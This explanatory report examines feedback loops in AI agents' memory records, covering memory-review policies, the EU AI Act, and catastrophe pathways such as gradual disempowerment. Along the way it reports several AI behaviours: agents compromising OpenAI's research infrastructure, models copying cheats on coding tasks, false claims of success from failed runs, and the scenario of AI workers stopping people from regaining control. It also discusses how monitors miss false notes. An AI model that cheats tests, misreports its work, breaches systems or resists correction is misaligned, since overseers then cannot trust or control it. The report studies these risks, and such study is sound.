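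Checking the records against the payment ledger may also miss those that came true because the company acted on them, since the ledger then agrees with the notes. To expose these, the company has to vary its decisions. It could take 50 customers whom the records mark as risky, offer ordinary terms to a random half, and keep the rest on harsh terms. In the earlier example, about 5 of the 25 on ordinary terms would default, compared with about 15 of the 25 on harsh terms. The risk is that the records were right all along, in which case the company would have extended credit on ordinary terms to about 15 customers who didn't pay.

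*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) automates a test of this kind for systems that handle a steady stream of cases. The method replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, such as "yes" for one group of cases and "no" for another, then swaps the two after, for example, 1,000 cases. It checks whether each kind of case became more or less common within each period. If the changes follow the swaps, the predictions are causing them, because a seasonal trend wouldn't reverse on the same schedule.

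The test has practical problems. It raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs where predictions had no influence, although its significance threshold was 1%. It needs long periods to detect weak effects, and the main experiments used streams of 100,000 synthetic cases. It detects changes in which cases arrive but misses changes in how a given customer behaves. The most serious problem is that real cases receive arbitrary predictions. A company could accept this when ordering its help articles but could hardly accept it when setting credit terms.

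### What people can review

People can't read everything agents write, so *When Not to Write Memory* proposes a policy, GovMem, that sends them only the doubtful cases. It groups similar observations from several agents, discounts those that share a source or a prompt, and looks for counterevidence. It then saves the candidate memory, rejects it or sends it to a person.

GovMem sent people 15% of the candidates in synthetic data and 69% of the 120 candidates drawn from the project's own agent logs and reports. The table compares GovMem with other policies on those 120 candidates, which people had labeled as safe or unsafe to save.

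| Policy | Sent to people | Unsafe share of what it saved automatically | Safe memories it saved automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count sources and check scope | 4% | 37.1% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 38% | 9.7% | 97.0% |
| Review everything not independent | 49% | 3.3% | 88.1% |
| GovMem | 69% | 3.2% | 44.8% |

The simple rule of reviewing every candidate memory that lacks independent support was as safe as GovMem and required much less reading. On the 35 candidates set aside for testing, GovMem's unsafe share rose to 11.1%, though the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. If a company's agents propose 200 memories a day and each takes two minutes to review, a person would need 4.6 hours to review the memories GovMem sends for review.

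Reviewers don't always agree. Two people independently labeled 133 candidate memories from public runs of coding agents and gave the same label to 58.6%. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a suspicious candidate or examine it further. No candidate was approved by both reviewers, and under the final labels none could be saved automatically, although eleven had passed an automated verification step. The rejected candidates included routine messages from test software, which looked like proof that something worked, and claims of success from runs that had failed.

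These reviewers saw the evidence beside each claim. Like the next agent, a manager who sees only a finished note can't check it against the evidence, and Atlassian's research suggests that polish makes flaws harder to notice. Review is therefore more useful if the screen shows the source next to the note, including any qualifiers such as "possible" that the note left out.

Whether a review is worth the time depends on four quantities. Let $p$ be the chance that the record is wrong, $d$ the chance that a reviewer notices, $L$ the loss that noticing prevents, and $c$ the cost of the review. It pays if

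$$p\,d\,L>c.$$

If a record has a 3% chance of being wrong, a reviewer catches half the errors and a review costs 2 euros, the review is worthwhile only when an error would lose the company more than about 133 euros. A rule that lets agents place 6,000-euro orders meets that threshold, and a small claim that hundreds of later tasks will reuse might too, but a note about a preferred delivery day doesn't. People's time is therefore best spent on permissions, shared rules and records that lead to irreversible actions. Kirchdorfer and colleagues would make this manageable by storing each company rule separately, with a link to its source and a department that owns it. The procurement department would then approve changes to invoice rules without reading the whole memory.

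### The EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they enter the market or go into use. Providers of these systems must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loop with suitable measures.

This duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

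| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Many company agents fall outside both groups. Annex III includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, so it would probably cover a lender's agent that keeps notes on individual borrowers, but probably not the wholesaler's file on another company. The Act applies to providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

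The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it's unclear whether the phrase covers an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory. In machine learning, learning usually means changing a model's weights, and on that reading the agent isn't covered. Similarly, a search engine whose index grows every day wouldn't normally be called a learning system.

But Article 15(4) refers to AI systems, not models, and an agent's memory is part of the system. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, describe adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. An agent that writes lessons from past cases and then handles new cases differently fits that description well. Excluding such agents would also leave out loops that work as the article describes. The broader reading seems stronger for agents that write their own lessons than for those that only search a growing archive.

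The word "biased" may also narrow the rule. The recitals mention feedback loops in connection with discrimination, so one false note about one borrower may not count as bias. Repeatedly recording the same suspicion about a whole group more likely would. However, another part of Article 15(4) requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. A provider would therefore still have to deal with errors in memory even if its system were found not to "continue to learn".

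Technical standards might eventually settle the question, but according to the European Parliament's timeline, only one harmonized standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Meanwhile, the duty falls on the provider, although the memory accumulates at the company that uses the agent. A provider can't inspect every customer's notes, so it would have to build in lineage, version history and a way to withdraw records.

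The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically over their lifetime, so that providers and users can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The general logging rule does not expressly require a list of the records an agent read before each decision, though it is hard to see how anyone could investigate a memory error without one.

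Six months may also be too short. If an agent wrote a false note in January and another agent relies on it in September, the log needed to explain the note may already have been deleted. A company that wants to trace such errors has to keep a record's lineage for as long as the record or anything derived from it remains in use. This can conflict with requests to erase personal data, because a full log holds another copy of the text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes deleting the text from the log but allowing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the text, to remain. Together with the links between records, the hashes would preserve the lineage.

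## Whether such loops could cause a catastrophe

A catastrophe means something like mass death or a permanent loss of people's control over their own future. This is far larger than the harm from a false note that may lose the wholesaler a customer, or a false permission that may cost a company $6,000 in catering. Loops in agents' records could lead to a catastrophe only if four conditions were met together.

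| Link | What it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors or altered goals persist | Records that survive attempts at correction | Direct, from experiments |
| Many organizations share them | Common models, software or pressures | Direct for models, indirect for organizations |
| People stop checking, or can't | Too much to read, misplaced trust or withheld evidence | Early signs, mostly at AI developers |
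| The affected systems control something vital | Authority over food, power, weapons or the building of AI | Mostly argument |

If $L_1$ to $L_4$ stand for the four rows, the probability of a catastrophe by this route is at most

$$P(L_1)\,P(L_2\mid L_1)\,P(L_3\mid L_1,L_2)\,P(L_4\mid L_1,L_2,L_3).$$

If each of the four factors is one half, the limit is about 6%, and if each is one tenth, it is 0.01%. Nobody knows the real values, so people who differ modestly on each factor can differ greatly on the risk. The factors also strengthen one another. For example, a company that has stopped checking its records will keep its errors longer. Multiplying four separate estimates would therefore give too low a figure.

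### The case for a gradual catastrophe

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects machine learning to make society better at getting what it can measure, which "could cause a slow-rolling catastrophe." The wholesaler can easily measure how many invoices its agents collect but not how much goodwill they destroy, so its agents will improve at collecting. Christiano also describes a second scenario, in which training produces systems that seek influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

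In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why people might not reverse course. Once they have handed most of the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from trying.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a related process, the "production web", in 2023. In their scenario, companies automate to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. If such companies can eventually supply one another with everything they need, they no longer have a commercial reason to protect people. In 2024 Critch gave a personal estimate of a 50% chance, on top of other risks from AI, that people gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction.

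*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labor. Governments need educated, cooperative taxpayers, and even a dictator needs human police officers, who can refuse an order. States that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies could be in a similar position.

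Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread between institutions, even though healthy ones might restrain the others, for instance when governments regulate markets. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Repairing one system can also weaken another. If a government supports everyone whose job AI has taken, people become more dependent on a government that relies less on their taxes. Because AI is cheaper and faster almost everywhere, every institution comes under pressure to hand work over to it at about the same time.

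In this argument, people could lose influence over the whole system even if every agent did exactly what its company wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar path, in which AI displaces workers until many can't afford basic needs. More generally, it describes gradual loss of control as small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

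Feedback loops in agents' records would matter to these accounts mostly because they make checking harder. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, are most concerned about failures that make other failures harder to catch, including memories that become "silently authoritative." They also describe calibration debt, which builds up when people's reliance on a system grows faster than the evidence for relying on it. For example, a manager who has approved 500 correct summaries will probably skim the next one, although 500 successes are little evidence that a rare, serious error won't occur. The paper cites studies in which people often accepted wrong advice from AI, but it offers a framework and no new measurements.

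### Whether many organizations would share the same errors

Correlated errors can turn ordinary failures into a systemic one. Suppose each of 100 companies has a 5% chance of acting on a false belief. If their errors are independent, five companies will be wrong on average, and the chance that 20 or more are wrong is around one in ten million. If all 100 rely on the same source for the belief, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that every company is wrong at once.

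Different models share weaknesses. Kim and colleagues found that they often give the same wrong answer. In the test with the missing audit-log team, agents from most of the builders misdirected requests in the same way. A fault in a popular memory software package can also affect every company that installs it.

But models also differ a great deal. Examples of cheating led Claude Opus 4.7 to cheat on most coding tasks but hardly affected GPT-5.5's first attempts. The same loop can also produce different errors from one run to the next. When Druck and Smith repeated the same question, the answers settled on different lists. Two companies whose early notes differ by chance may therefore entrench different mistakes.

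Models that share a weakness will more often make the same kind of error than the exact same error. For example, agents at many companies might read a refusal as a permission, but each false permission would concern a different supplier. Most of these errors would cause only local damage.

Similar errors can still add up when the companies do business with one another. Suppose a recession makes many customers pay late, and agents at most wholesalers record this as a sign of poor character. If those wholesalers all demand prepayment in the same month, customers run out of cash and default, which seems to confirm the records. This could deepen a recession, but it would take much more to make the damage permanent. None of the experiments followed an error from one real company to another, so the link between shared weaknesses in models and failures across an economy is still an inference.

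### Agents that help build AI

At AI developers, the loop can change a model's weights, which stay fixed in other organizations. Agents there write the code, logs and research notes that people and other agents use to train the next model. If an agent misreads an experiment and records that a safety filter makes no difference, a later agent may train the next model without the filter, and that model may then help check its successor.

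Developers now delegate a large part of this work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how its researchers use agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures. The table adds figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's September paper, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

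| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI: success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI: agent workdays for each human workday | 3.1 (August 2026) | 5.7 (October 2026) |
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development that Claude led | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
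| Anthropic: share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |

The mix of tasks changed, so part of OpenAI's gain may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. People also still direct the agents. In the first half of the year, OpenAI reports, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. Researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said agents had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

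Agents also watch training runs, where an unnoticed fault could pass into the next model. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of such tasks but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for running finished models.

Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A Claude model now reviews proposed changes before they are merged, and another judges whether coding sessions succeeded. Claude also helps measure how much of the company's research Claude leads. If these models share a blind spot, the company's success figures won't reflect the errors they all miss.

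*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Anthropic's figures on oversight. In August, an automatic system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and around 50 of these reach a person. That could be adequate if most flags are trivial. A bigger worry is that systems built to catch dangerous actions would probably miss a plausible false sentence in a research note.

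Outsiders can see even less. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR saw that evidence, so the redactions limit the public more than the assessors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announces a plan to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

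In a recent case from mathematics, an error spread to dependent work before it was caught. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that a day later the company withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. An error in a note claiming that a training method is safe could be harder to catch. A mathematical argument contains nearly everything a reader needs to check it, but the safety claim may depend on experiments that few people can repeat.

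Anthropic warns that today's rare cases of misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors." It also describes another possible future, in which capable models find better ways to keep AI safe. There is direct evidence that developers delegate much of this work to models and that errors can spread through what agents write. So far, only argument supports the claim that errors would accumulate across generations of models.

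### Why the chain may break

Most records are eventually tested against evidence that no agent wrote. If the wholesaler demands prepayment from good customers, some will leave for a competitor, and the loss will show up in its sales. Other errors come to light when a warehouse runs out of stock, a machine breaks, or an injured person sues. A company with enough bad records will shrink even if nobody finds the notes that caused the problem.

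Protection against false records should often be strongest where the stakes are highest. A power grid fails if a substation is broken, whatever is written in the maintenance log, and a patient gets worse on the wrong drug. People therefore tend to discover false records about vital physical systems faster than false records about a customer's character. Operators of those systems also have strong reasons to keep instruments and inspections that don't depend on agents' notes.

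OpenAI changed its practices in response to an outside event, the July 2026 breach. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and expanded its monitoring.

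Better models can catch errors as well as introduce them. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its website and estimated that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the underlying bugs before release. The expert engineers who wrote the code had missed these bugs.

Many loops also stabilize, or do enough visible damage that someone stops them. When Zhang and colleagues' models rewrote their own notes, scores eventually fell. A company could notice a similar fall in its completion rates, delete the stored notes and start again from the original documents. In some tests, agents without memory did about as well as agents with it, so restarting might not hurt performance much.

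*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out a weakness in the gradual accounts, which assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. The economy that builds AI needs customers, electricity and working institutions, so a crisis severe enough to disempower people might slow AI as well.

### The limits of outside correction

Markets correct errors that cost a company money, but may not correct those that harm other people instead. If every wholesaler demands prepayment, customers cannot buy on credit elsewhere, and no wholesaler loses sales to a more generous one. Checking self-confirming records against results won't correct them either, because the results agree with them. This argument about errors overlaps with one by Kulveit and colleagues, who expect AI to pursue profitable harms more effectively than people do.

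Correction can also work and still fall behind. The average number of uncorrected errors equals the rate at which they arise multiplied by how long each one lasts:

$$N=\lambda T.$$

If agents make one serious error a week and a company takes ten weeks to discover each one from outside facts, it has about ten undiscovered errors at any time. If the agents then do eight times as much work at the same error rate, it has about 80, even though it discovers each error as quickly as before. Better models could prevent this increase if error rates fell as fast as the volume of work grew.

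Some problems are corrected only after an accident. That can work when a warehouse runs out of stock, but not when a society doesn't survive the catastrophe. OpenAI also introduced its safeguards only after agents had compromised its systems. The July restrictions sharply reduced the computing power used for reinforcement learning while teams adapted. In August, OpenAI imposed further security rules on its Astra models, and computing power for training them fell by 59.2% the following week. The total changed little, however, because other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, according to OpenAI. The rules worked for the riskiest model, but the episode fits the view that competitive pressure leads developers to shift their efforts when one activity is restricted.

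An automated reviewer that catches a third of the bugs behind past incidents also leaves most of them undetected, and it may be worse at spotting mistakes typical of the model that wrote the code. Deleting a memory store is a strong remedy only while a company still has the original documents and people who know how the work should look. Anthropic quotes an employee who, on days when everything breaks, realizes "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

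The last link may be the easiest for people to control, because they decide which systems agents may operate. OpenAI says that people still judge its research results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. But this protects against a bad record only if those people can check the experiments themselves instead of relying on the agents' summaries.
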